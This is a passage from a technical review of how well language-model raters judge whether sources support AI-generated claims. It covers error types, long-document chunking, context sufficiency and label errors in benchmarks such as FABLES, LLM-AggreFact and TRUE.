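Wrong acceptances don't build up in the same way, so a rater that is lenient towards individual claims can still be strict towards long answers. It can miss an unsupported claim and still reject the answer because it rejects another claim. Suppose the same rater has a TNR of only 0.60 and one of the ten claims is unsupported. To pass the answer, it has to accept the unsupported claim (probability 0.40) and all nine supported ones (0.63), which happens 25% of the time. With three unsupported claims, the answer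 passes about 4% of the time.

Real errors are probably not independent. A rater that has trouble with paraphrase, for example, will make many mistakes on an answer that paraphrases heavily and few on one that copies the source. When errors cluster like this, more good answers pass. In the extreme case, all the wrong rejections fall on 5% of the answers and the other 95% pass. The 60% figure is best read as a warning that the effect can be large. Developers can avoid most of the effect by reporting the average over claims, but anyone deciding whether to show a particular answer to a user needs a verdict on the whole answer.

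### Shared wording

Godbole and Jia trace many of the errors to word overlap. They measured overlap with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the source. For example, a source might read "The council approved the budget on Tuesday after rejecting the mayor's amendment". The claim "The council approved the mayor's amendment on Tuesday" is false, but six of its seven word pairs appear in the source. The claim "Councillors passed the spending plan" is supported but shares no word pairs with the source.

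They grouped the datasets by task and sorted the claims in each group into five bins by how much their wording overlapped with the source. The raters often accepted unsupported claims with high overlap, and in summaries and long answers they caught only about half of them. All the raters also rejected supported claims more often when overlap was low than when it was high. Relying on overlap therefore makes the raters too lenient or too strict, depending on how the answer is written.

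The pattern doesn't prove that raters count matching words, because claims that share few words with the source may also be harder to judge. Checking them takes more inference, and the human labels may be less reliable there too. Changing a claim's wording while keeping its meaning tests this more directly. Godbole and Jia cite a study by Ramprasad and Wallace from the same period, which found that such edits can raise a system's score.

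Two GPT-4 systems in ExpertQA suggest how much this could matter. One wrote its answer and then looked for sources to attach, while the other retrieved passages and then wrote its answer from them.

| Labels from | Unsupported claims, sources added afterwards | Unsupported claims, written from sources |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| Bespoke-7B | 74.8% | 18.7% |

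People found the two systems about equally well supported, while GPT-4 Turbo rated them 43 points apart. Word overlap is a plausible explanation, because answers written from a passage tend to borrow its wording, unlike answers written beforehand. Godbole and Jia note that people sometimes saw more of the source than the raters did, which could also make a rater reject claims that people accept. Either rater would have badly misled a developer who used it to choose between these two designs.

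The trained raters seem to depend more than GPT-4 Turbo on claims sharing wording with the source. In one part of RAGTruth, systems turn structured data about businesses into prose, so the claims share little phrasing with the source. People found 3.5% of GPT-4's claims there unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 1.5%, Bespoke-7B 9.9% and MiniCheck-FT5 57.7%. Having to split a long document into pieces can also make raters reject supported claims, which the next section covers.

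### Credit for partial support

Under the AIS rule, a partly supported claim counts as unsupported, so a rater that gives credit for partial support accepts too much. GPT-4o was lenient at TREC largely in this way, giving the middle grade to 44% of the sentences for which NIST's assessors found no support. When there is no middle grade, the rater has to decide whether partial support counts as a yes or a no, and its instructions may not specify which.

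There is some evidence that accepting partly correct sentences is not the raters' main problem on LLM-AggreFact. If it were, splitting sentences into smaller claims should help, because a smaller claim is less likely to be only partly correct. Godbole and Jia report that the MiniCheck developers tried this and saw little improvement. However, splitting can introduce mistakes, which may have offset some of the benefit.

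A rater can also make the opposite mistake and reject an answer for leaving something out. AIS doesn't require an answer to be complete. A source can fully support "the council met on Tuesday" even if the reader wanted to know what the council decided. A rater prompted to check whether an answer is "correct and comprehensive" is also judging completeness, so it will look too strict when compared with AIS labels.

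### The rater's own knowledge

A rater may also judge a claim by what it learned in training instead of by the source. It may then accept a true claim that is missing from the source, or reject a claim in the source that contradicts the rater's training. The full-context rater probably relied on its training when it accepted "something to sit in" as Peter Pan's idea of a pram. People also rely on outside knowledge, and the TREC researchers suspected some of NIST's assessors of doing so.

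Single cases can't show how common the problem is, but some of the long answers in LLM-AggreFact allow a rough test. Two systems, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Alpaca, wrote these answers without seeing the documents that people later checked them against. People found similar shares of their claims unsupported, 79% for GPT-3.5 and 76% for Alpaca. GPT-3.5 knows more than Alpaca, so more of its unsupported claims are presumably true, and a rater that relies on its own knowledge should be more lenient towards GPT-3.5. As a rater, GPT-4 Turbo showed this pattern, underestimating the unsupported share by 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 8 points for Alpaca.

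But the difference was even larger for MiniCheck-FT5 (13 points for GPT-3.5 and 1 for Alpaca), a far smaller model that must contain much less knowledge, so knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5's claims may also have been closer to the documents in topic and phrasing, which would have caused errors in both raters.

A cleaner test uses altered passages, such as the one in which Yue and colleagues replaced the apostle Paul's name with John's. A rater that follows the text will accept "John" and reject "Paul", and one that answers from memory will do the reverse. With a few dozen items like this in a validation set, a developer could find out whether a particular rater's prior knowledge is a problem. These items matter most when the sources are famous, as with *Les Misérables*, and much less for internal documents that no model saw in training.

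### Three raters from 2026

In three studies from 2026, newer raters also differ in whether they accept too much or reject too much, although only two of the studies test how well raters judge whether a source supports an answer. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* compares an answer with an official reference answer, without access to the Korean fire-safety rules. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%.

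Those figures are shares of all the answers, so they understate the grader's error rate on supported ones. People judged 72.0% of the answers correct. The grader passed 85% of those and caught 97% of the incorrect ones. Overall, it rated 62.1% of the answers correct, about 10 points too few. The grader and the system it graded were both GPT-4o, so if the grader preferred its own answers, the preference was too weak to make it lenient.

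The grader seems to have penalized differences in detail. It was prompted to judge whether an answer was correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the official one, and it sometimes failed accurate answers that were less or more specific. One question was whether any places on an open-air vehicle ramp can do without fire detectors. The official answer was that an exemption for places open to outside air might apply, and that the fire station could advise. GPT-4o's answer listed that exemption along with seven others, and people accepted it, but the grader did not. If the rules contained all eight exemptions, an entailment rater with access to them would have had no reason to reject the answer for its extra detail.

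In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions for groundedness (whether the university's policy documents support the answer) and correctness, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

| | People's average | GPT-5.4's average | Weighted kappa | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
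| Groundedness | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 28 of 39 |
| Correctness | 1.24 | 1.44 | 0.14 | 18 of 43 |

On groundedness, the judgement of support, GPT-5.4 was almost unbiased on average. It still differed from the human score on 11 of 39 answers, so its errors must have largely cancelled out. The three human raters agreed with one another much more often, all giving the same score on 90% of the answers, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain GPT-5.4's errors.

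GPT-5.4 was clearly lenient when rating correctness. Each question had a reference answer, but Farinas and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5.4 was given it. If it wasn't, it had to rate correctness using only the retrieved passages and what it learned in training, and it might have accepted answers that accurately repeated an irrelevant passage.

GPT-5.4's leniency nearly disappeared when the answers improved. Farinas and colleagues repeated the test with a version of the chatbot's model that runs at full numerical precision, and human raters' average correctness score rose from 1.24 to 1.43. GPT-5.4 had given the weaker version an average of 1.44, and it gave the better one 1.48 over three runs. A university that relied on GPT-5.4 alone would have concluded that the lower-precision version was nearly as good.

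*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses a rater to judge support, but the source is an image. The rater reads a model's explanation of why a picture is or isn't persuasive and decides whether the visible evidence supports it. The first rater the researchers chose, GPT-5, had a kappa of only 0.15 with the majority vote of three people. Kappa rose to 0.42 after they rewrote the guidelines, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra. Because they made these changes together, it's unclear which helped most.

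On 300 new explanations, the improved rater was usually stricter than the human majority when they disagreed. In 78.6% of disagreements, it rejected an explanation that the majority accepted. When it accepted an explanation, people agreed 96.4% of the time, and Lee and colleagues suggest using it to screen for well-grounded explanations.

That second figure is less impressive if most explanations were well grounded. Suppose, for illustration, that the rater accepted 250 of the 300, wrongly in 9 cases, and wrongly rejected 33 of the other 50. These counts fit both percentages. People would then have accepted 274 of all 300 explanations, or 91%, compared with 96% of those the rater accepted, so screening would have added little. The rater would also have accepted 9 of the 26 explanations that people rejected, for a TNR of 0.65. A rater can therefore be stricter than people in most disagreements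 and still accept about a third of the unsupported explanations.

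## How much of the source must the rater see?

A rater that sees too little of the source rejects supported claims because the supporting passage is missing, while one that sees all of a very long source is more likely to accept false claims because it overlooks the detail that refutes them. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested raters on claims about recent novels and found both errors. When GPT-4 Turbo saw the whole book instead of a few retrieved passages, the share of true claims it accepted rose from 67% to 93%, but the share of false claims it caught fell from 59% to 41%.

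### Rating without the source

A rater without the source has to rely on what it remembers and on how plausible a claim sounds. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, three models rated 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the collection that Godbole and Jia used, with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but their accuracy was almost the same without the document.

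Most of the gain came from the rater wrongly rejecting fewer supported claims, down from 43% to 15%. Together with the balanced accuracy, this implies that the share of unsupported claims it caught rose less, from a little under 60% to a little over 70%.

A better model can't make up for a missing source, as an example from the same paper shows. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information. A rater given only this cautious reply flagged no errors in three separate runs. Given the passages as well, it flagged that one of them included a range of prices per square foot.

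In a different kind of test, Bohnet and colleagues varied how much of the source two raters saw and measured how often the raters agreed. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of answers to questions about *Les Misérables*. Without any text, they gave the same verdict on 71.2% of 500 comparisons (kappa 0.30). With up to 4,000 tokens of retrieved passages, they agreed on 75.4% (kappa 0.50).

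Agreement rose by about 4 points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. Kappa rose more because the raters' verdicts became less lopsided, which lowered the agreement expected by chance from about 59% to 51%. Swapping the labels of the two answers hardly changed agreement (76.2%) or kappa (0.48).

The 86% agreement with the whole book isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures in this series, because it compares Gemini with itself on repeated runs, and a model should agree with itself more often than with a different model. None of the three figures measures accuracy, since raters can agree on a wrong verdict. Both models also knew *Les Misérables* from training, which probably raised their agreement when they had no text.

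### FABLES: claims about 26 new novels

To check summaries of 26 books, Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure, because paying people to read novels just for this task would be very expensive. The books average 121,000 tokens and were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

Five language models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. A reader of the book, who could refer to the full text, then labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partially supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence where possible. Labelling the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200, for a total of $5,200 across the dataset.

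To test raters, the researchers chose seven books of under 125,000 tokens and kept only the claims that readers had marked as faithful (654) or unfaithful (69). The rater had to decide whether each of these 723 claims was true, using one of four kinds of evidence:

- nothing at all
- the quotations that the human reader had picked for that claim
- five passages of up to 256 tokens each, selected by BM25, a search method that looks for passages sharing words with the claim and gives rare words more weight
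- the entire book

GPT-4 Turbo rated the claims in all four conditions, while Claude 3 Opus rated them only with the entire book. The table also includes two programs that each give the same answer for every claim.

| Evidence | Rater | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful | Faithful claims accepted (TPR) | Unfaithful claims caught (TNR) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.31 | 0.17 | 18% | 80% | 49% |
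| Human-picked quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.26 | 52% | 83% | 67% |
| BM25 passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.25 | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.39 | 93% | 41% | 67% |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.96 | 0.58 | 95% | 59% | 77% |
| – | Always "faithful" | 0.95 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| – | Always "unfaithful" | 0 | 0.17 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Kim and colleagues report the F1 scores. The last three columns are calculated from their published counts for the whole-book raters and from the F1 scores for the other conditions.

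The two constant programs serve as baselines for the F1 scores. A program that always answers "faithful" agrees with the readers on 90% of the claims and gets an F1 of 0.95 for faithful claims. Given the whole book, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the readers on only 88% of the claims, and Claude on 92%. With no evidence and no prior information about the books, GPT-4 Turbo rejected most claims, whether true or false, and got the same F1 for unfaithful claims as a program that rejects everything.

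F1 is higher for both labels when the rater sees more text, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the whole book works best. But as GPT-4 Turbo saw more text, it became far better at accepting faithful claims and caught fewer of the unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy was the same with a few quotations as with the whole book.

The passages are still a poor way to find errors. With BM25 passages, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 260 claims, of which only 41 (16%) were unfaithful. With the whole book, it rejected 76, of which 28 (37%) were unfaithful, and Claude rejected 72, of which 41 (57%) were unfaithful. A person who rechecks every rejected claim would waste much less time with a whole-book rater, but would never see the 41 unfaithful claims that GPT-4 Turbo accepted when given the whole book.

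The errors of the whole-book raters also almost cancel out in the overall score. Readers found 90.5% of the 723 claims faithful, while GPT-4 Turbo's ratings would give 89.5% and Claude's 90.0%. The share drops to 64% when the rater sees BM25 passages instead of the whole book, and to 49% when it sees the human-picked quotations.

Claude's TNR of 59% is uncertain because there were only 69 unfaithful claims, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 70%. Kim and colleagues also left out the 126 partially supported claims in the seven books because people's judgements of them are more subjective. These claims count as unsupported under the AIS rule and are probably harder to catch than plain errors, so a rater that has to apply the rule to all the claims would probably have a lower TNR.

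GPT-4 Turbo also seems to have been lenient towards its own summaries. It caught 3 of the 17 unfaithful claims in them, compared with 25 of 52 in summaries by other models. Claude caught 9 of the same 17, so the claims weren't unusually hard to catch. The samples are small, but the gap is a reason not to let a model rate its own work.

### What it takes to refute a claim

A rater needs only the relevant passage to confirm that something happens in a novel, but it can need much more of the text to refute a claim. In one FABLES summary, a character called Patricia confronts June about a stolen manuscript. The reader rejected this claim because Patricia never confronts June. No single passage shows this, so a rater can be sure only if it has checked every scene where the confrontation might take place.

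About half of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analysed across the dataset require indirect reasoning to refute, meaning more than one step from the text. These claims made up 75% of the ones Claude missed when given the whole book. Directly refutable claims made up 37% of the unfaithful claims but only 14% of Claude's misses. GPT-4 Turbo also missed 24 of the 28 claims that Claude missed, so adding it as a second rater would have caught only four more.

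Human-picked quotations probably did so poorly at supporting true claims because the people who picked them knew the book. A person who remembers the story can make sense of a short extract that would puzzle anyone else. When Kim and colleagues reviewed a set of quotations, 56% contained all the evidence needed and 35% contained part of it. Some claims have no suitable quotation. One reader remarked that, for claims about writing style and intent, the only accurate citation would be the whole book.

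### When a few passages are enough

Retrieval works much better on short sources. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested a rater that looked for errors in answers based on a few retrieved passages. The rater found 92.7% of the marked errors with the full source and 90.8% with only the three sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the text. False alarms rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. Removing the closest sentences and keeping everything else nearly tripled the false alarms.

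FABLES used five passages that averaged about 1,100 tokens in total, or 1% of an average book. This fraction is only nominally similar, because the relevant facts could be hundreds of pages apart. Searching for passages that resemble a claim is also inherently limited when the claim is false. If a claim invents a confrontation between Patricia and June, the search can find scenes with them, but it can't find a passage showing that the confrontation never happened.

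A small amount of irrelevant text did less damage than missing text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* mixed the true source with 2, 5 or 10 unrelated documents, and the share of errors the rater found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the source with a document from another item was much worse, producing 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the true source and 12.4 with no source. A developer who is unsure which passages are relevant should therefore include a few too many.

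It would also help to know whether the passages contain enough information before asking the rater for a verdict. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a test for this, which counts a text as sufficient for a question if it allows some plausible answer. The test can be run without an answer, whereas an entailment rater checks whether the text supports a particular one.

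For example, the text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The text then supports the answer "France" and not "the United States", but it is sufficient whichever answer a system gives.

The distinction helps developers interpret a rejection. If the passages are insufficient, "unsupported" may only mean that the search missed the right page, and the developer should retrieve more text before concluding that the answer is wrong. If the passages are sufficient, they support a different answer, which is stronger evidence that the rejected one is wrong.

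Joren and colleagues had models judge whether a text was sufficient to answer a question, using 115 question-and-text pairs that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, was right on 93% (95% confidence interval about 87% to 96%). An NLI classifier that checked whether the text entailed the reference answer was right on 83%. It missed 27% of the sufficient texts, which makes sense because a text can answer a question without supporting the reference answer.

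Retrieving more text from the same search may not solve the problem. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of sufficient texts, while raising it from 6,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 55% of the texts were insufficient. Strong models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient, by guessing well or using information from training. An entailment rater given the same text should reject many of those correct answers, because the text doesn't support them.

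The test is limited on long sources because it covers only the passages supplied. An early chapter may be sufficient to establish that a character is alive, even though the character dies near the end. A rater given only that chapter will confidently reject a true claim about the death.

### Splitting the source into chunks

When a source is too long for the rater, developers can split it into chunks, have the rater judge the claim against each chunk, and accept the claim if any chunk supports it:

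verdict(document, claim) = maximum over chunks of verdict(chunk, claim),

where 1 means supported and 0 means unsupported. Every part of the source gets read, but never together with the other parts. In the earlier example about George Harrison's age, if his date of birth and the album's release date are in different chunks, neither chunk supports the claim that he was 25, and the rater will reject it.

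Godbole and Jia measured this effect with Bespoke-7B, a rater that can read long documents whole. On documents of more than 500 words, they compared its verdicts when it read the whole document with its verdicts when it read chunks of about 500 tokens. With chunks, it returned 6% fewer "supported" verdicts on average. Its TPR fell and its TNR rose, meaning it rejected more of both the true and the false claims.

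To find out which claims were affected by splitting the document, Godbole and Jia measured each claim's word overlap with the whole document and with the best single chunk. A claim that overlaps more with the whole document draws on wording from more than one chunk. Among those claims, more than 10% changed from "supported" to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed the other way on any dataset. When one chunk contained all the matching wording, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed on 9 of the 11 datasets, and Godbole and Jia attribute these changes to noise. Splitting therefore penalizes systems that combine facts from distant parts of a document, which users often want them to do.

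Chunking made rating stricter on Godbole and Jia's shorter documents, but it could make a rater too lenient on a whole novel. A book of 121,000 tokens yields about 240 chunks, and a false claim passes if the rater wrongly accepts it on any one of them. If the chance of a wrong acceptance were 0.1% per chunk, independent across chunks, the rater would pass about 21% of false claims. At 1% per chunk, it would pass about 91%. Real errors would cluster in the few chunks that resemble the claim, so the actual rates would be lower.

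### Long texts and newer models

The FABLES raters date from early 2024, and some later models handle long inputs better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models as judges on 243 items of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 was about 81% accurate at every length. Kev-4B, a small model designed to make quick decisions, reached 78% at 4,000 tokens, which was statistically indistinguishable from the larger judges. Its accuracy fell by about 20 points at 8,000 tokens and to 44% at 64,000. The 44% figure covers only nine items, because Kev-4B does not accept inputs of more than 65,536 tokens. This limit left 27 items unscored, most of them in the longest group. A developer who validated Kev-4B only on short texts would have missed the drop in accuracy.

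Some of the other quick-decision models refused many more inputs for being too long. Two of them, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, scored about 46% overall, with refusals counted as errors, but 74% and 70% on the items they answered. Refusals are easier to deal with than wrong verdicts, since a developer can see them and send those items to another rater.

These results only cover texts up to about half the length of an average FABLES novel. *LongNovel* (2026) tests summaries of novels in two languages, with source texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. It concludes that the models it tested still can't reliably detect errors in the summaries. But all of them were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the finding is weak evidence about the largest current models.

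Tests of models that answer questions, rather than rate answers, suggest that length is still a problem. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every model was less accurate on the longer documents. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 points. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things that weren't in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3% to 12%. A rater that accepts a claim about something absent from the source makes a similar mistake, so its TNR may well fall with length too.

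Extra text can impair a rater's reasoning even when it finds the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested whether models could both recite the relevant text and use it to solve a problem. On a task of adding up variables, 30,000 extra tokens cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 96% to 11%, while its recitation of the evidence fell only from 100% to 83%. On school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 88% to about 76%. Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, and newer ones probably lose less. Still, a correct quotation is weak evidence that the rater reasoned correctly from it.

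One remedy in that paper is to have the model write out the relevant evidence before solving the problem. A rater can likewise quote its evidence before giving a verdict, whereas the full-context rater in the NarrativeQA test quoted passages only afterwards. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a similar test on short sources, in which the source sentences were numbered and the rater had to cite one for each error it reported. False alarms fell from 3.4 to 2.9 per error-free answer, and the share of errors the rater caught fell by only 0.5 percentage points.

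The position of the evidence can also matter. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models could verify many claims from memory alone, but that their accuracy with a source depended on how the evidence was arranged in the input. A validation set for long documents should therefore include claims whose evidence appears at the beginning, middle and end.

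The test set should also have enough false claims. *CLIPPER* (2025), which uses 479 public-domain books averaging 90,000 tokens, has a good design for this. It pairs each true claim with a false one that differs only in a small detail, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A rater that always answers "true" scores 0% instead of 90%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. A rater with Claude 3 Opus's error rates from FABLES would get about 57% of pairs right if its errors were independent, and one with GPT-4 Turbo's rates would get 38%.

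None of these studies measured how many false claims a current frontier model catches when it reads a whole novel. GPT-5.6's steady accuracy suggests that the 2024 figures understate how well the best models now perform, but a developer with book-length sources would have to test this.

### When people saw more than the rater

A rater can also look worse than it is because the people who labelled the validation set had more information than the rater. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets of human judgments about whether evidence supports a claim. In several of them, the labellers had read a whole web page and copied out a short extract, but the rater saw only the extract. The labellers had usually also read the earlier claims in the same answer.

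Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5 and attributed 26.8% of them to this difference in information and another 66% to overlooking or misreading details. The sample included up to 50 errors from each dataset, so these percentages don't give the rate for any particular dataset.

Both examples of the information gap that Li and colleagues print are debatable. In the first, the claim is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002, and the extract says that by 2026 Ireland will have been absent from the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". People accepted the claim and GPT-3.5 rejected it. Li and colleagues say the extract can't support the claim, but a careful rater could have subtracted 24 from 2026 and accepted it. In the second, the claim is that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, and the extract, from a page about that season,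 says that "Pickler and her partner" won. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim and people rejected it, apparently because the extract doesn't give her first name. Most readers would probably side with GPT-3.5. So some of the 26.8% may be ordinary mistakes by the rater or by the people.

Showing the rater everything the people saw may not help. When Li and colleagues added the question, the full answer or both to GPT-3.5's input, its scores didn't improve and sometimes fell. When it saw the question, GPT-3.5 sometimes rejected a supported claim for not properly answering the question. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a related problem for raters that have no source. One such rater rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer, perhaps because the question led it to come up with its own answer, though the two prompts also differed in wording. These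 results don't justify hiding the question when the rater needs it to understand a short answer such as "2018".

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, gave their rater the question and the surrounding text. They were testing Claimify, a method for splitting answers into claims, and wanted to know whether each claim followed from the sentence it came from. Some of the methods they compared it with use the entire answer to write a claim, and a rater with less context might wrongly reject claims that include information from elsewhere in the answer. They therefore let the rater see the same context that each method had used. The same rule makes sense for rating answers about documents. If a system wrote its answer from a whole report, a rater that sees only two pages will reject some claims that the rest of the report supports.

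The researchers checked the rater, GPT-4o, on 80 random claims that they had labelled themselves. GPT-4o disagreed with them on 5 claims (94% agreement, with a confidence interval of about 86% to 97%), while an older NLI model disagreed on 32 in one configuration and 12 in another. However, GPT-4o judged that 89% to 99% of claims followed from their sentences, depending on the method, or about 96% on average for the sample's mix of methods. If that is roughly right, a program that always answered "yes" would have disagreed with the researchers on only about three of the 80 claims. The check is good evidence that GPT-4o rarely rejects a claim that follows from its sentence, but the sample had too few claims that don't follow to show how often GPT-4o catches them.

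## What if the ground truth is wrong?

Label errors usually make a good rater look worse than it is. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of yes-or-no items, the labels are right on 90%, and the two sets of errors are independent. The rater matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of items) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%), so its agreement rate is 86%. Even a perfect rater would score only 90%. But a rater can look better than it is when it shares the labels' errors. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the labels, it would score 100% despite being wrong on 10% of items.

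Label errors affect the rarer label most. If the source supports 800 of 1,000 answers and the labels are wrong for 10% of both supported and unsupported answers, they mark 260 answers as unsupported, 80 of which are actually supported. A rater that judges 95% of each kind correctly rejects 175 of the 260, so its measured TNR is 67%. A developer would conclude that the rater accepts a third of unsupported answers, when it actually accepts 5%.

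### Why labels go wrong

Some labels are wrong through carelessness. In BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies paired with source texts, one source introduces Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The original label marks the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of an error that a second reading corrects. Rereading helps less when a reference answer is outdated, like "2016" for Clemson's last championship, or comes from the wrong document, like the NarrativeQA answers based on the summary of a remake. The reader has to check the right source to notice these errors.

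Other items are ambiguous. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes one whose verdict depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football team. They are, but a reader has to know this already. If the instructions don't specify how much outside knowledge to use, a written rule would settle the matter.

Careful readers can also interpret the same text differently. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) had annotators check claims about customers against transcripts of contact-centre conversations. One customer was "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived. Some annotators accepted the claim that this customer was frustrated, while others thought concern was not enough to support it. Neither reading is a mistake, so a single label for this item would be arbitrary.

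### How many labels are wrong?

Nahum and colleagues looked for labelling errors in four datasets from TRUE, a collection of texts labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. Four language models, including GPT-4, labelled 160 items from each dataset, and the researchers combined the models' labels. Two of the researchers then relabelled the items whose combined label differed from the original. They worked separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed the items on which they disagreed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

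| Dataset | Task | Models and label disagreed | Label was wrong | Share of all 160 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 | 27 | 17% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies | 55 | 34 | 21% |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 28 | 13 | 8% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 6% |
| Total | | 182 | 84 | 13% |

The models agreed with the original labels on 72% of the items and with the corrected labels on 85%. But when they disagreed with an original label, they were wrong more than half the time, so replacing every disputed label with theirs would have made the dataset slightly less accurate. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the original was wrong over two-thirds of the time, so their confidence helps to identify the real errors.

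If the two experts' decisions were right, the 13% label error rate is a minimum for these items, because nobody re-read the 458 on which the models and the label agreed. If the models and the label were both wrong on 3% of those, there would be about 14 more label errors. The experts made mistakes too. Before their discussion they agreed on only 76% of the items they read (kappa 0.49), and afterwards on 93% (kappa 0.85). In 69% of the changes, an expert switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because the other had spotted a discrepancy. A single reader is therefore likely to miss some unsupported details.

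Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 items from 14 datasets, 11 of them from the LLM-AggreFact collection that Godbole and Jia used to compare raters. Four models checked each item, and three other models judged the explanations of any model that disputed the label. Two of the researchers then read each of the 344 remaining items and found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 mistakes by the models. Wrong labels and ambiguous items together make up 16% of the 1,749. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full datasets, because they had removed many unclear statements and balanced the labels before the audit.

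Unlike Nahum and colleagues' experts, who worked blind, these readers saw a model's reasoning and decided whether it was correct. Seeing it may have made them more likely to agree with the model's verdict, as GPT-4o's labels seem to have done with the assessors at TREC.

Most of the corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported", since the number of supported items rose from 872 to 897 even though the ambiguous items had been removed. Godbole and Jia found that raters accept about a third of claims labeled unsupported, but some of those claims may really be supported. Most of their datasets have few unsupported claims, so even a low rate of label errors could lower the measured TNR considerably. The raters may be less lenient than they appear, although the audit can't show by how much.

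### What corrected labels do to rankings

When Nahum and colleagues corrected the labels in their test, GPT-4 rose from third of nine models to first, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that they had trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth. It had probably learned some of the labels' mistakes.

The method partly explains these changes. The researchers rechecked a label only when their models' combined verdict differed from it, so corrections could only move labels towards that verdict, which GPT-4 had helped to produce. GPT-4o wasn't among those models, but its accuracy still rose from 74% to 83%. However, it may well make many of the same mistakes as GPT-4. The ranking also depends on the measure used, the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a model's scores separate the two labels. When ranked by accuracy,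 a small model trained for entailment remained ahead of GPT-4, with 87%.

Seo and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding the four models that had checked the items from their ranking. After the corrections, MiniCheck, a small model trained for the task, dropped from second place to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second. However, OpenAI also developed two of the four excluded models. Also re-reading items that the small models dispute would make the comparison fairer.

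The method has a stronger effect on the ambiguous items. An item could enter this group only if at least one model had disputed its label, so similar models were bound to score badly. On these items, o1 had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of only 9.4 out of 100, far worse than guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the datasets follow different conventions for unclear cases. Because of how the items are selected, a test set built from disputed items is not suitable for estimating a rater's overall accuracy.

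### When experts write the labels

Even experts can mislabel claims. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports about their own fields. This is harder than judging support from a single source, because the specialists had to search the literature. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, and the researchers had inserted an error into four in five of these. The specialists were right on 60.8% of the tests, so they missed between roughly a quarter and a half of the inserted errors.

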